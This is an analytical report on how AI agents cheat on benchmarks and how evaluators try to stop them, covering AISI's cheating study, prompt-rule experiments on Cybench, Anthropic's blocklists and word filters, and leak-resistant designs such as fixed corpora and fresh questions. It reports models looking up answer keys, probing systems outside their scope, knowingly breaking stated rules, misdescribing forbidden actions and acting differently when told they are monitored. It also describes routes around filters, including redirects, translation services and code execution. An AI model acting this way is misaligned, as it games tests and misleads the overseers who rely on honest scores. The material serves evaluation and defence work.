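In a July 2026 study, AISI gave five models hacking tasks in simulated environments, where each had to find a hidden flag. Every task came with a written scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. A monitoring model then read each run's reasoning and actions and labeled both the whole run and the individual steps. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed.

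The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, so GPT-5.4's rate corresponds to 67 runs. At that sample size, each rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so chance could explain the order of the three OpenAI models. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

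These rates are far higher than CAISI's, partly because they include attempted cheating, while CAISI's include only successful cheating. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them.

The overall rates include several behaviors besides looking up solutions online, which GPT-5.6 Sol did the most. In other cases, models targeted systems outside the task or tried to extract the answer from the testing software. Only the lookups resemble what happened on BrowseComp, so the overall rates are a poor estimate of how often a browsing agent would search for an answer key.

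AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more. But in an earlier experiment, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly, and according to NIST, more capable models generally cheated more on them. The two results may be compatible, because passing these benchmarks by cheating takes skill as well as willingness, whereas AISI also counted clumsy attempts.

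The study gives some support to both sides of the misalignment dispute. When AISI asked models about their actions, the models often described forbidden ones as allowed, and the institute thinks some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. If models misread written rules, it may be unreasonable to expect them to follow an unwritten one. But some models explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which confusion does not easily explain.

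AISI thinks training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix than catching them, though it may be difficult. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a study that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which may be a sign of progress.

### Stating the rules in the prompt

Evaluators who can't retrain a model can at least tell it which sources it may use. CAISI recommends that the prompt state all the rules the evaluator intends to enforce, and no others. If a rule is left out, the scores partly measure how each model interprets the omission, while an overly broad rule blocks legitimate work.

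CAISI had made both mistakes. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, it had never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up any additional information about the software flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code and study it. The new prompt allows the source code but forbids detailed analyses of the flaw and ready-made attacks. Clearer rules also led the models that reviewed transcripts to raise fewer false alarms.

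For BrowseComp, a rule might read:

> You may use any public source except collections of test questions and pages that give this question together with its answer. If you open such a page by accident, say so and do not use it.

The second sentence is necessary because an agent often can't tell what a page contains before opening it. The evaluator also has to enforce the rule, or a model could gain by ignoring it. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if violations are rare, and building an automatic check into the scoring if they are common.

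*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether such rules work. The researchers ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles, with web search available, under three prompts. The first had no rule about cheating. The second had a plain rule to solve the puzzle legitimately and not search for the flag or solution. The third had a strict rule that listed the forbidden actions, said the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure. A judge model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then checked the transcripts.

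| Result | No rule | Plain rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Puzzles passed with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Puzzles passed without cheating | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: runs with an attempt, out of 23 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The plain-rule column covers only 21 models, because one of xAI's Grok models mostly stopped without trying under that prompt.

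Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat seven times with no rule, seven times under the plain rule, and once under the strict rule. Each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt, and the researchers warn that differences of four puzzles or fewer may be chance, but the drop from seven to one is larger than that. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 15 attempts with no rule to two under the plain rule, so an evaluator can't assume that wording that works on one model will work on another.

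The study also gives reason to doubt that cheating raised scores much. Kouremetis and colleagues divide a model's total passes by its clean ones. Without a rule, only 8 of Opus 4.8's 19 passes were clean, so they conclude that its score was 2.4 times too high. Under the plain rule, however, it passed 20 puzzles with no detected cheating, so it could apparently have solved most of them honestly but had looked up answers because that was easier. Across the 21 models that ran under both prompts, total passes hardly changed, from 205 to 204. Some cheating may have become harder to detect, but on these puzzles the models seem to have looked up many answers they didn't need.

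Even under the strict rule, eight of the 22 models passed at least one puzzle by cheating. Cases of searching the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but cases of looking for the answer in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore recommend rules as a low-effort first layer, alongside technical barriers.

In earlier tests, stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1% on the coding benchmark ImpossibleBench, and a no-cheating instruction lowered the pass rate by 29% on CTFusion, a set of hacking puzzles. All of this evidence comes from coding and hacking, so it may carry over only partly to browsing tests, where the task itself is to search the web for the answer and the rule has to distinguish pages the agent may use from pages it may not.

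### When the rule gives the test away

A rule against using answer keys reveals that one probably exists. Opus 4.6 ran hundreds of failed searches before identifying its question as a possible benchmark item, but the sample rule above would reveal this before the first search. A model that ignores the rule could then look for the answer key from the start. Kouremetis and colleagues recorded seven cases in which a model mentioned the strict rule in its reasoning and then broke it, compared with one for the plain rule.

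This drawback is probably acceptable in a test of search ability, because the evaluator can check the transcript for visits to the key. It matters more if the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is watching. The strict prompt differed from the plain one in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the models responded to the list of forbidden actions, the threat of failure or being told they were monitored. If they responded to the monitoring, the improvement might not last in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 cooperated more with misuse when researchers weakened its internal signs of being in a test, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

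CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt had the same problem. It warned models that their actions would be monitored and that looking up public attacks would make them "fail the interview". The new rules don't mention monitoring or an interview, though one still says that one kind of attempt "will be judged a failure".

An evaluator could instead write the rule as an ordinary research instruction, such as "Base your answer on original documents and name the page that supports each step." A librarian might tell a colleague the same thing, so the wording reveals little about a test. The rule would also exclude an answer copied from the key without supporting pages. But BrowseComp's answers are easy to check once found, so an agent could take the thesis title from the key and then look for pages that support it, much as Opus 4.6 did in one of its two successful runs. The final reply could look the same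 as one reached through research, and only the transcript would show whether the agent found the answer before the evidence.

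## Blocking leaked pages during a test

A rule in the prompt protects a test only if the model follows it. An evaluator can also have the harness check each search and page request against a blocklist and withhold whatever matches, whether or not the model was looking for leaked answers.

### Anthropic's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam

Anthropic published the blocklist it used for Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam in an appendix to the model's system card. The list has 27 short text patterns. The harness removes forward slashes from the patterns and the requested web address and converts both to lowercase. It then blocks the page if the address contains any of the patterns. A pattern such as "thesis-quiz/answers" would also block an address containing "Thesis-Quiz//Answers".

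Ten of the patterns block whole sites, including Hugging Face, the exam's own site, the site of one of its makers, and several services where students share homework answers and documents. Blocking a whole site also blocks copies uploaded there later, but it removes everything else on the site too. Short patterns can also block unrelated sites. For example, one of the ten is Hugging Face's short address, "hf.co", which also occurs in the address of any .com site whose name ends in "hf".

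Two more patterns are fragments of the benchmark's name. They block copies on any site, including those Anthropic has never looked at, but only if the page's address contains the name. A copy with "hard-questions-2025" in its address instead would not be blocked.

The remaining 15 patterns block particular documents. Six cover two research papers, because each paper has separate addresses for its summary, its PDF and its web version. The other nine cover single pages, such as a social media post, a forum thread and a few articles. Blocking single documents barely limits the agent, since the rest of each site stays open. But someone has to find every page first, and the patterns don't block the same text at a new address.

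### Filtering by words and dates

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a second filter for BrowseComp, based on a page's text rather than its address. The harness withholds any search result or fetched page whose text contains the benchmark's name, in capitals or lowercase. Press accounts of Anthropic's March report said that filtering out results containing the benchmark's name worked best.

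That is plausible, because people who copy a dataset, publish a transcript or discuss a question usually name the benchmark. Filtering on that one word can therefore block pages that nobody at Anthropic has found yet, whereas most address patterns only block leaks that someone has already noticed. The filter would also have hindered Opus 4.6, which searched for BrowseComp by name. But Anthropic doesn't say how many leaks the filter stops, so outsiders can't check how much better it is.

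A word filter misses any page that reveals an answer without naming the test, such as the forum post with the title of the moss thesis, or most homework sites. It also misses pages where the test's name appears only in an image or the poster has abbreviated it.

Filtering out pages that contain the benchmark's name suits BrowseComp, because the name is an invented word that few useful pages contain. It would be much harder to do for GAIA, the benchmark that Opus 4.6 first suspected. Gaia is also the name of a Greek goddess and a European space telescope, so the filter would hide many pages about mythology and astronomy.

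With a date limit, the harness hides every page newer than the benchmark, including copies, discussions and transcripts, so evaluators don't need a list of pages to block. For BrowseComp, the limit would be April 2025. Perplexity's agents scored lower on two benchmarks when Han and colleagues applied a date limit.

The limit depends on accurate dates, and a page can keep its original date after someone adds an answer to it. If a library scanned the moss thesis last year, the limit would block a document the agent needs, even though the thesis is half a century old. A date limit also leaves pages with answers open when a benchmark is built from older material. Medical exam questions, for example, may have been online with their answers for years before a researcher put them in a benchmark.

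### Why a filter on one tool is not enough

A browsing agent can receive leaked text through its search tool, its fetch tool or the programs it runs. Anthropic's blocklist for Opus 4.6 covered the search and fetch tools.

Filtering only the fetch tool or only the search tool can still expose leaked content. If an evaluator filters only the fetch tool, the agent can't open the forum post about the thesis, but the search tool still returns a snippet long enough to contain a title. If the evaluator filters only the search tool, the post no longer appears in the results, but the agent can still reach it by following a link from another page or typing in an address it remembers from training.

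Even with both filters in place, a page may be reachable under another address. For example, a translation service fetches a page and displays it under the service's own address, so a filter that checks only the requested address doesn't block it. Redirects can also get past such a filter unless the harness checks the final address. A word filter works better here because the text stays the same when the address changes, although a translation may change the words.

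Code execution can bypass all of these protections. If the agent's programs can connect to the internet, the agent can download a file without using the search or fetch tool, so filters in those tools don't apply. To prevent this, the evaluator has to cut off the machine's network access or send all its traffic through the same filters. The filters in the tools still apply when a program only calls the search and fetch tools, as Anthropic's setup allows.

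An evaluator can also test an agent without code execution. According to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, the Chinese delivery company Meituan tested its model LongCat-2.5 on BrowseComp with only a search tool and a page-reading tool. Without code execution, an agent can't run a program to decode the answer key, though it can still read a plain-text copy. It also can't filter forty thousand rows of ship arrivals, so the test no longer measures the same ability.

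For its September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic restricted the fetch tool to addresses that had already appeared in the run, for instance in search results or as links on fetched pages. In internal testing, Anthropic had found that a model free to choose any address could use outside services to make web requests beyond the harness's control. The restriction also stops an agent from opening a leaked file whose address it remembers. However, an agent can no longer get the next volume in an online archive by changing "1968" to "1969" in the address, as a human researcher might.

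A filter can also reveal the test to the agent. If the harness returns an error for only one dataset site, the agent may reasonably conclude that it is taking a benchmark. Silently removing the site's pages from search results avoids this hint, but the agent may then spend a long time looking for them.

### What developers have disclosed since March 2026

Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a longer blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, with 42 patterns, but none for BrowseComp. Anthropic wrote that some BrowseComp answers had leaked online "with no easy way to identify them" and had probably ended up in the model's training data, where a web filter can't block them.

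To estimate how much the model remembered, Anthropic gave it the 1,266 questions with no tools and with its thinking mode off. It answered 24.0% correctly. In some runs, though, it wrote more than 5,000 tokens, working through the possibilities from general knowledge, which doesn't look like reciting a stored answer. Among the shorter runs, 15.1% of the answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization.

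It is only a rough limit. A model could remember an answer and still discuss it at length, and that run would not count as short. On the other hand, the model could presumably have found many of the remembered answers by searching, so memory probably added much less than 15 points to its score of 86.9% with tools. Anthropic was stricter with MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures. It left that score out of the same card because it had found many of the test's images in the training data and could not determine their effect.

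The May card for Opus 4.8 includes a BrowseComp blocklist of 14 patterns, in addition to the word filter. The patterns cover the benchmark's name, the official file and its code, three whole sites, four research papers and four individual documents. The word filter probably makes some of these unnecessary, but an address pattern can block a file even when the harness can't read its text.

That card's list for Humanity's Last Exam has 40 patterns, two fewer than in April, but it blocks more pages. Anthropic replaced twelve patterns for four papers with the papers' catalogue numbers, which match any address that contains them. So the number of patterns is a poor measure of how much a list blocks.

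By September, Anthropic's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam had grown to 73 entries. Many of the new entries block sites through which an agent could reach other pages, such as Hugging Face mirrors, a web archive at seven addresses, a translation service, and code search engines. One entry covers a group of pages on a shopping site. Anthropic doesn't give the reason, but its BrowseComp agents had left traces of their searches on shopping sites.

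The September list no longer includes the exam's own paper or the two fragments of its name. The card doesn't explain this either, and another filter may now cover them. The card has no BrowseComp section, so it doesn't show how the May filters for that benchmark have changed. Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November, so its current filters may be different again.

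For OpenAI, Google and Moonshot, the public leaderboards relay some of the test settings but no filters:

| Model | Benchmark | Filters and settings reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 42 address patterns |
| Claude Mythos Preview | BrowseComp | No list printed; estimate of memorized answers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Humanity's Last Exam | 40 address patterns |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | BrowseComp | 14 address patterns and a word filter |
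| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 73 address patterns and a restricted fetch tool |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | BrowseComp | Effort setting; no filter listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | BrowseComp | Search, browsing and Python tools; no filter listed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | BrowseComp | Context, step and sampling settings; no filter listed |

The details for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Steel.dev, and those for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from LLM Reference. Both sites summarize the developers' announcements, so if no filter appears in an entry, the company may still have used one, and may even have disclosed it. But people who compare the models on these leaderboards can see only that Kimi K3.1 Pro could take 500 steps, not which pages it could open.

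### What filtering costs

Filters remove useful pages along with leaked ones. The loss is probably small on Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions depend more on reasoning than on finding a rare document, but it could be serious on BrowseComp. For example, a local history society's page about the lighthouse keepers might survive only in a web archive, and an evaluator who reused Anthropic's September list unchanged would block one such archive completely.

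This also makes the effect of a filter hard to interpret. The drop in accuracy that Han and colleagues saw after blocking Hugging Face could have come from losing access to answers, to evidence or to both. An evaluator could separate the two by having the harness record every page it withholds and checking whether those pages contained the question and its answer.

Blocklists also need constant updating. Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam nearly tripled between February and September, although the benchmark's questions had been public since early 2025. Some of the new entries may cover old leaks that Anthropic had missed, and others may cover pages that appeared later.

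Scores from before and after such a change are not strictly comparable. The Mythos Preview card lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam with tools of 64.7% for that model and 53.1% for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 score matches Anthropic's original February score, so it apparently comes from a test with the shorter blocklist. The shorter list probably favored Opus 4.6 by leaving more leaked pages within reach, and Mythos Preview's lead of 11.6 points is too large for this to matter much.

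Smaller gaps between scores are more of a problem. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reran its older models on BrowseComp with the improved blocklist and warned that their results would differ from those in earlier cards. This is the right way to compare models, but it doesn't show how much the blocklist changed the scores, because Anthropic also changed the thinking mode and the handling of long contexts. But Steel.dev lists Opus 4.8's new score of 84.3% directly above Opus 4.6's old score of 83.7%. These scores are 0.6 points apart, or about eight questions, and they come from different setups as well as different models.

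### Publishing filters with the score

Han and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers report their measures against leaks alongside their final scores. This matters more now that the leading scores are closer together. On BrowseComp, Moonshot's 92.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 0.6 points above GPT-6 Astra's score, and Steel.dev lists 91.2% for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. Pang and colleagues found with other agents that leaks can add more to a score than these gaps, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects search ability unless they know which filters the developers used.

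One objection to publishing a blocklist is that agents can use it to find the leaks. Anthropic's lists for Humanity's Last Exam include the exact addresses of pages that discuss or reproduce the exam, and they don't block Anthropic's own site, which hosts the system cards containing the lists. An agent that Anthropic is testing would gain little from reading the card, because the harness would refuse to open the listed pages. But an agent that another company is testing with a shorter list could open them. The BrowseComp list carries less of this risk because it blocks pages by the words they contain, so a filter that can read the card would block the card too.

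This is a reason to be careful about how much to publish, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. A developer can name the kinds of filter, the tools they cover and the date of the list without publishing any addresses, and can share the full list privately with other evaluators. It could also publish a fingerprint of the list, a short code computed from its contents, so that an auditor could later confirm which version the developer used.

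Disclosing a blocklist doesn't by itself make two scores comparable. If one company blocks 14 patterns and another blocks 70, readers know that the tests differed but not by how much. Reporting how many requests the harness refused would help. If it blocked pages on only three of 1,266 questions, the filter can hardly have changed the score, though leaks it missed could have. If it blocked pages on 200, an independent evaluator would have good reason to rerun both models with the same list.

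## Tests built so that no lasting key is online

Evaluators who filter the live web have to keep finding new copies of the same answers. Benchmark makers can avoid some of this work by designing the test differently. Wang and colleagues, who measured leaks on medical exam questions, recommend isolated test environments, private test sets and freshly generated questions.

### A fixed corpus in place of the live web

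*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has agents search a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents instead of the live web. It uses 830 of the 1,266 original BrowseComp questions.

BrowseComp gives an answer to each question but not the pages that support it, so the researchers first had to find those pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to search the web for evidence supporting every clue. For the moss thesis, that would mean a page about the goalkeeper, another about the lighthouse keeper, and the thesis itself. The model produced no usable evidence for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download every page it had cited.

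Fourteen university students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue, and if a passage was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed. The work took over 400 hours, or about half an hour for each question that passed.

A corpus of only supporting pages would make the search too easy, so the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, ran them on Google, and added the results as distractors. Each question has an average of 6 supporting documents and 76 distractors.

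An agent that can search only this corpus can't reach a Hugging Face copy, a forum post or another agent's transcript, as long as the evaluator also blocks network access for any programs the agent runs. The corpus could include a page that gave away an answer in 2025, but because the corpus doesn't change, somebody has to check for such pages only once.

The same query also returns the same documents next year, which makes results repeatable. Chen and colleagues built the corpus mainly for this reason, and to separate the skill of the model from the quality of its search engine. They tested each model with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that ranks them by similarity of meaning:

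| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Search-R1 32B | 3.9% | 10.4% |

A better search tool alone raised GPT-5's score by 14 points. GPT-4.1 got 93.5% right when it was given all the supporting documents instead of having to search for them, so almost all of the difficulty is in finding the pages.

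These scores don't carry over to the live web. The project page for *BrowseComp-Plus* lists GPT-5 at 59.9% with Google search, which is between its two results on the corpus. Scores also depend on how much of each document the agent sees. In the main experiments, the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents.

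A hundred thousand documents is tiny next to the web. To see whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million more pages. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding search and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The researchers conclude that the smaller corpus is enough to compare systems. They tried only two models on the larger one, though, and both were weak. (They also describe it as ten times larger, when it is nearly a hundred times larger.)

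If the frozen pages are stored only as text, an agent can't follow a link from a club's history page to a player's biography. A later add-on, *BCP-Link*, restored 63,371 links between the documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) let agents search the same documents with terminal commands instead of a search index. But no tool can find a page that the corpus lacks, so an agent may get stuck if it takes a route the corpus's makers didn't foresee.

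The design does not prevent a model from answering from memory. The 830 questions and their answers come from BrowseComp, so a model that read a decoded copy in training can recall the answers during the test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could answer many BrowseComp questions without any tools.

### How much search agents already know

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study with contributors from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, examines this problem in three experiments and introduces a benchmark meant to avoid it.

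In the first experiment, the researchers gave the models four tries at each question, without tools. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions under pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of the four tries is right. A pass@4 score can be much higher than accuracy on a single try. If the model got each solved question right only once in four tries, its average single-try accuracy would be about 11%.

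For the second experiment, the researchers used the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, which labels the documents that support each answer. They removed all of those documents and left the distractors, so the models could still search but could not find anything that confirmed the right answer. Every model did worse than it had with no search.

The third experiment traced where the agents' search queries came from. The researchers attributed a query to the model if its key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and to the search if it had first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries came from the model itself, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. The researchers also checked whether agents used the supporting documents they retrieved. They counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within three rounds.

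| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Search, supporting documents removed (pass@4) | Retrieved evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 30.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | not given |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | not given |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | not given |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | not given | not given | 32.2% |

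*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it. The first experiment supports this well, since a model without tools can rely only on memory and reasoning. But the experiment can't show whether the knowledge came from ordinary pages or from a leaked answer key.

The second result is harder to interpret. The prompt without tools instructed the models to commit to their best guess and not overthink, while the search prompt called for rigorous cross-checking of sources. A model that drops a half-remembered title after fifty fruitless searches may be following its instructions. The distractors are also pages that Google returned for parts of the question, which makes them well suited to misleading an agent.

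I would not read much into the third result alone either.

A good human researcher also searches on hunches. Someone working on the moss thesis would soon guess that the islands are the Faroes and search for them, although no search result had suggested it. The low use of retrieved evidence is more worrying, because those agents had already retrieved the right document.

### Questions about the past 90 days

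Each of the 335 questions in the LiveBrowseComp benchmark depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. A question such as "How did the goalkeeper's old club do in the cup this April?" has no answer before April, so a model whose training data ends in March can't have learned the answer in training.

The researchers drew their facts from six constantly updated databases covering world news, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. They excluded famous events, because models may learn them quickly through later training, and facts that could still change, such as a film's total earnings. They kept about 1,000 of 459,000 news articles.

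Paid annotators then wrote the questions. Three other annotators attempted each question with ordinary web search, and the researchers discarded it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes. Three verifiers also looked for older pages that could replace each recent page the question relied on. If they could replace all the recent pages, the researchers discarded the question because it didn't depend on new information.

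Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models did far worse than on BrowseComp:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
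| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper describes the drops as roughly 25 to 40 points, but across all 11 models they run from 14 to 36.

Harder questions could also explain the lower scores, so the researchers had a separate group of people try both tests. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took about as long on each. This is good evidence that memory accounts for much of the gap. The agents' behavior also suggests this. They solved many BrowseComp questions within a few steps, as if checking a guess, but those quick successes mostly disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

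The claim that BrowseComp rankings no longer predict performance is weaker. BrowseComp's rank correlation is 0.87 with its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp. With only 11 models, that difference could easily be due to chance. The top four models on LiveBrowseComp also score within about three points of each other, too close to rank them on 335 questions.

Writing fresh questions by hand takes a lot of work. Each one needed an author, several rounds of checking by three people, and a fourth person to settle disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the benchmark hard to scale.

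### Questions written by agents

In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent tried to remove the human labor by having three AI agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, write the questions. The agents wrote 400 in English and 400 in Chinese, using facts from after January 1, 2026.

One agent starts from a recent person, product or event, searches the web for facts about it, and drafts a question. A second agent checks whether the new facts are credible and removes older facts that are too well known. A third agent draws the question as a graph, in which each point is a person, place or property and each line is a step of reasoning. If the graph shows a clue that leads nowhere, or a shortcut to the answer, the first agent revises the question. The agents repeat this at least five times.

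Six models then attempted each question three times. The researchers dropped a question if all six models could answer it, or if more than 80% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the question has a second solution. When people checked 400 of the finished questions, 87.8% passed every test of accuracy and clarity. If the rest of the set is similar, about 98 of the 800 questions have some fault, and agents can lose points on those even when they make no mistake.

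Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese. It still got 9.0% and 14.0% without tools, so remembered knowledge helps more on these questions than on LiveBrowseComp's. The clues can include older facts, and a strong model can sometimes guess the answer from those. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-best scores without tools in both languages, perhaps because it had helped choose clues that it knew.

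The low scores with tools partly reflect a limit of 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions at maximum effort and scored 16.5%, but it scored 34.5% at a lower effort setting. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the limit on 26.2% of the English questions. Anthropic's BrowseComp tests allow agents millions of tokens, so the difference between Opus 4.8's 46.2% here and its 84.3% on BrowseComp shouldn't be attributed to memory.

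Building the set automatically still took about 40,000 hours of GPU time, or 50 hours per question, and about 121,000 searches and page visits. The paper promises updates "at minimal cost" in its introduction, but later gives the high cost as one reason to update only once a year.

### How long a question stays fresh

The 90 days in LiveBrowseComp refer to how recent the facts were when the researchers built the test. How long the questions stay useful after that depends on whether the answers reach an agent through its training or through its search tool.

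A model cannot answer a question from memory until its developer trains it on data collected after the question was published. The delay can be long or short. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model's public web data ended in May 2025, about nine months earlier. LiveBrowseComp was published in May 2026, and a September system card from Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1, which has training data up to June. That data could have included the questions, in which case they were exposed within four months of their release.

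*LiveBrowseComp* justifies its window by saying that 90 days "comfortably exceeds" the usual delay in collecting training data. That reasoning seems backwards, since a fact is new to a model only if it is more recent than the model's training data. The scores below 2% support the window better, but they apply only to the 11 models in the study, so each new model needs its own test without tools.

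Freshness protects a question for much less time against a browsing agent, perhaps only days unless the evaluator filters the web. Both teams published their datasets on Hugging Face, and both papers print sample questions with answers. An agent can find these as soon as a search engine indexes them.

EvoBrowseComp's yearly update would not catch this. Before each update, the Tencent researchers plan to ask the best available models every question without tools and remove the questions that most of them answer correctly. This finds questions that models have learned, but it can't find one whose answer is on a public page, because the models can't open the page. An evaluator could also search for each question's exact wording, which would take little effort for 800 questions.

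LiveBrowseComp archives its older versions so that others can reproduce its results. A developer could also run a new model on both an old version and a new one. If the model does much better on the old version, and people find the two equally hard, leaks or memory are a likely explanation.

### Private test sets

The maintainer of a private test set publishes neither the questions nor the answers, and usually scores a model by sending it the questions through its developer's ordinary online service and grading the replies. Other maintainers, such as GLUE's, publish the questions but withhold the answers, and run a grading server. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis's description of its methods, the physics benchmark CritPt uses such a server.

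Google DeepMind published a current example, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), on November 24, 2026. It introduces 544 short prompts that people find easy but models still sometimes get wrong. The leaderboard is on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. About 20% of the prompts are public, and these cover all the categories, so outsiders can see what kinds of prompts the test includes. The maintainer can also use them to detect leaks, because a model that has learned the public prompts should do noticeably better on them than on the private ones.

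This arrangement requires outsiders to trust Google to grade fairly, although it owns Kaggle and ranks its own models against those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders also can't check the private prompts for errors. Google has to trust its rivals not to save and train on the prompts that reach their servers.

Humanity's First Exam doesn't test browsing. A private test that does has another weakness, because agents have to put parts of the questions into search queries that go to outside companies. In the LiveBrowseComp experiments, eleven models attempted 335 questions four times each, for a total of 14,740 runs. They searched through Serper and fetched pages through Jina. A private test on the same setup would send its questions to both companies.

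An agent that thinks it has found the moss thesis will often search for the title to confirm it, so the search company's logs may hold the clues and the proposed answer close together. Some shopping sites also turn queries into public pages, as Anthropic noticed, so part of a private question can become public even if nobody leaks the file.

A maintainer can prevent this by combining a private test set with a fixed corpus. The agent then searches documents on the maintainer's machine, so no search company sees the queries. The company that runs the model still receives the questions unless the test is done in a secure enclave. The maintainer would also have to build a new corpus for each new set of questions, which would probably take about half an hour of checking per question, as it did for BrowseComp-Plus.

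Shao and colleagues found a very low rate of flagged runs on Tencent's internal browsing test, which is the best evidence that private questions help.

### What maintainers changed after March 2026

OpenAI is not publicly known to have changed or withdrawn BrowseComp after Anthropic's report, and was still using it in September 2026 to compare GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models. A new cipher or a login would achieve little now, because people already have the old file and its key. Only new questions would restore the test, and OpenAI has not announced any.

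The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, have reduced it to a 1,000-question successor called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the new version as "refined and updated". Its questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The makers are not known to have cited leaked answers as a reason for the change.

HLE-Diamond appears to be public, since Artificial Analysis lists it as a public dataset. The company runs it without tools, so models can't look up the answers during its tests, though they could still have memorized them. Answers to any questions kept from the original exam are also in copies already online, so an evaluator who gives models web search on HLE-Diamond still needs a blocklist.

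The exam's makers were worried about search before Anthropic's report. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, explains that they removed questions that models could easily answer by searching, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. They used GPT-4o's search models and Perplexity's Sonar, which suggests that they made the revision in 2025. Removing searchable questions addresses a different problem from copies of the answer key.

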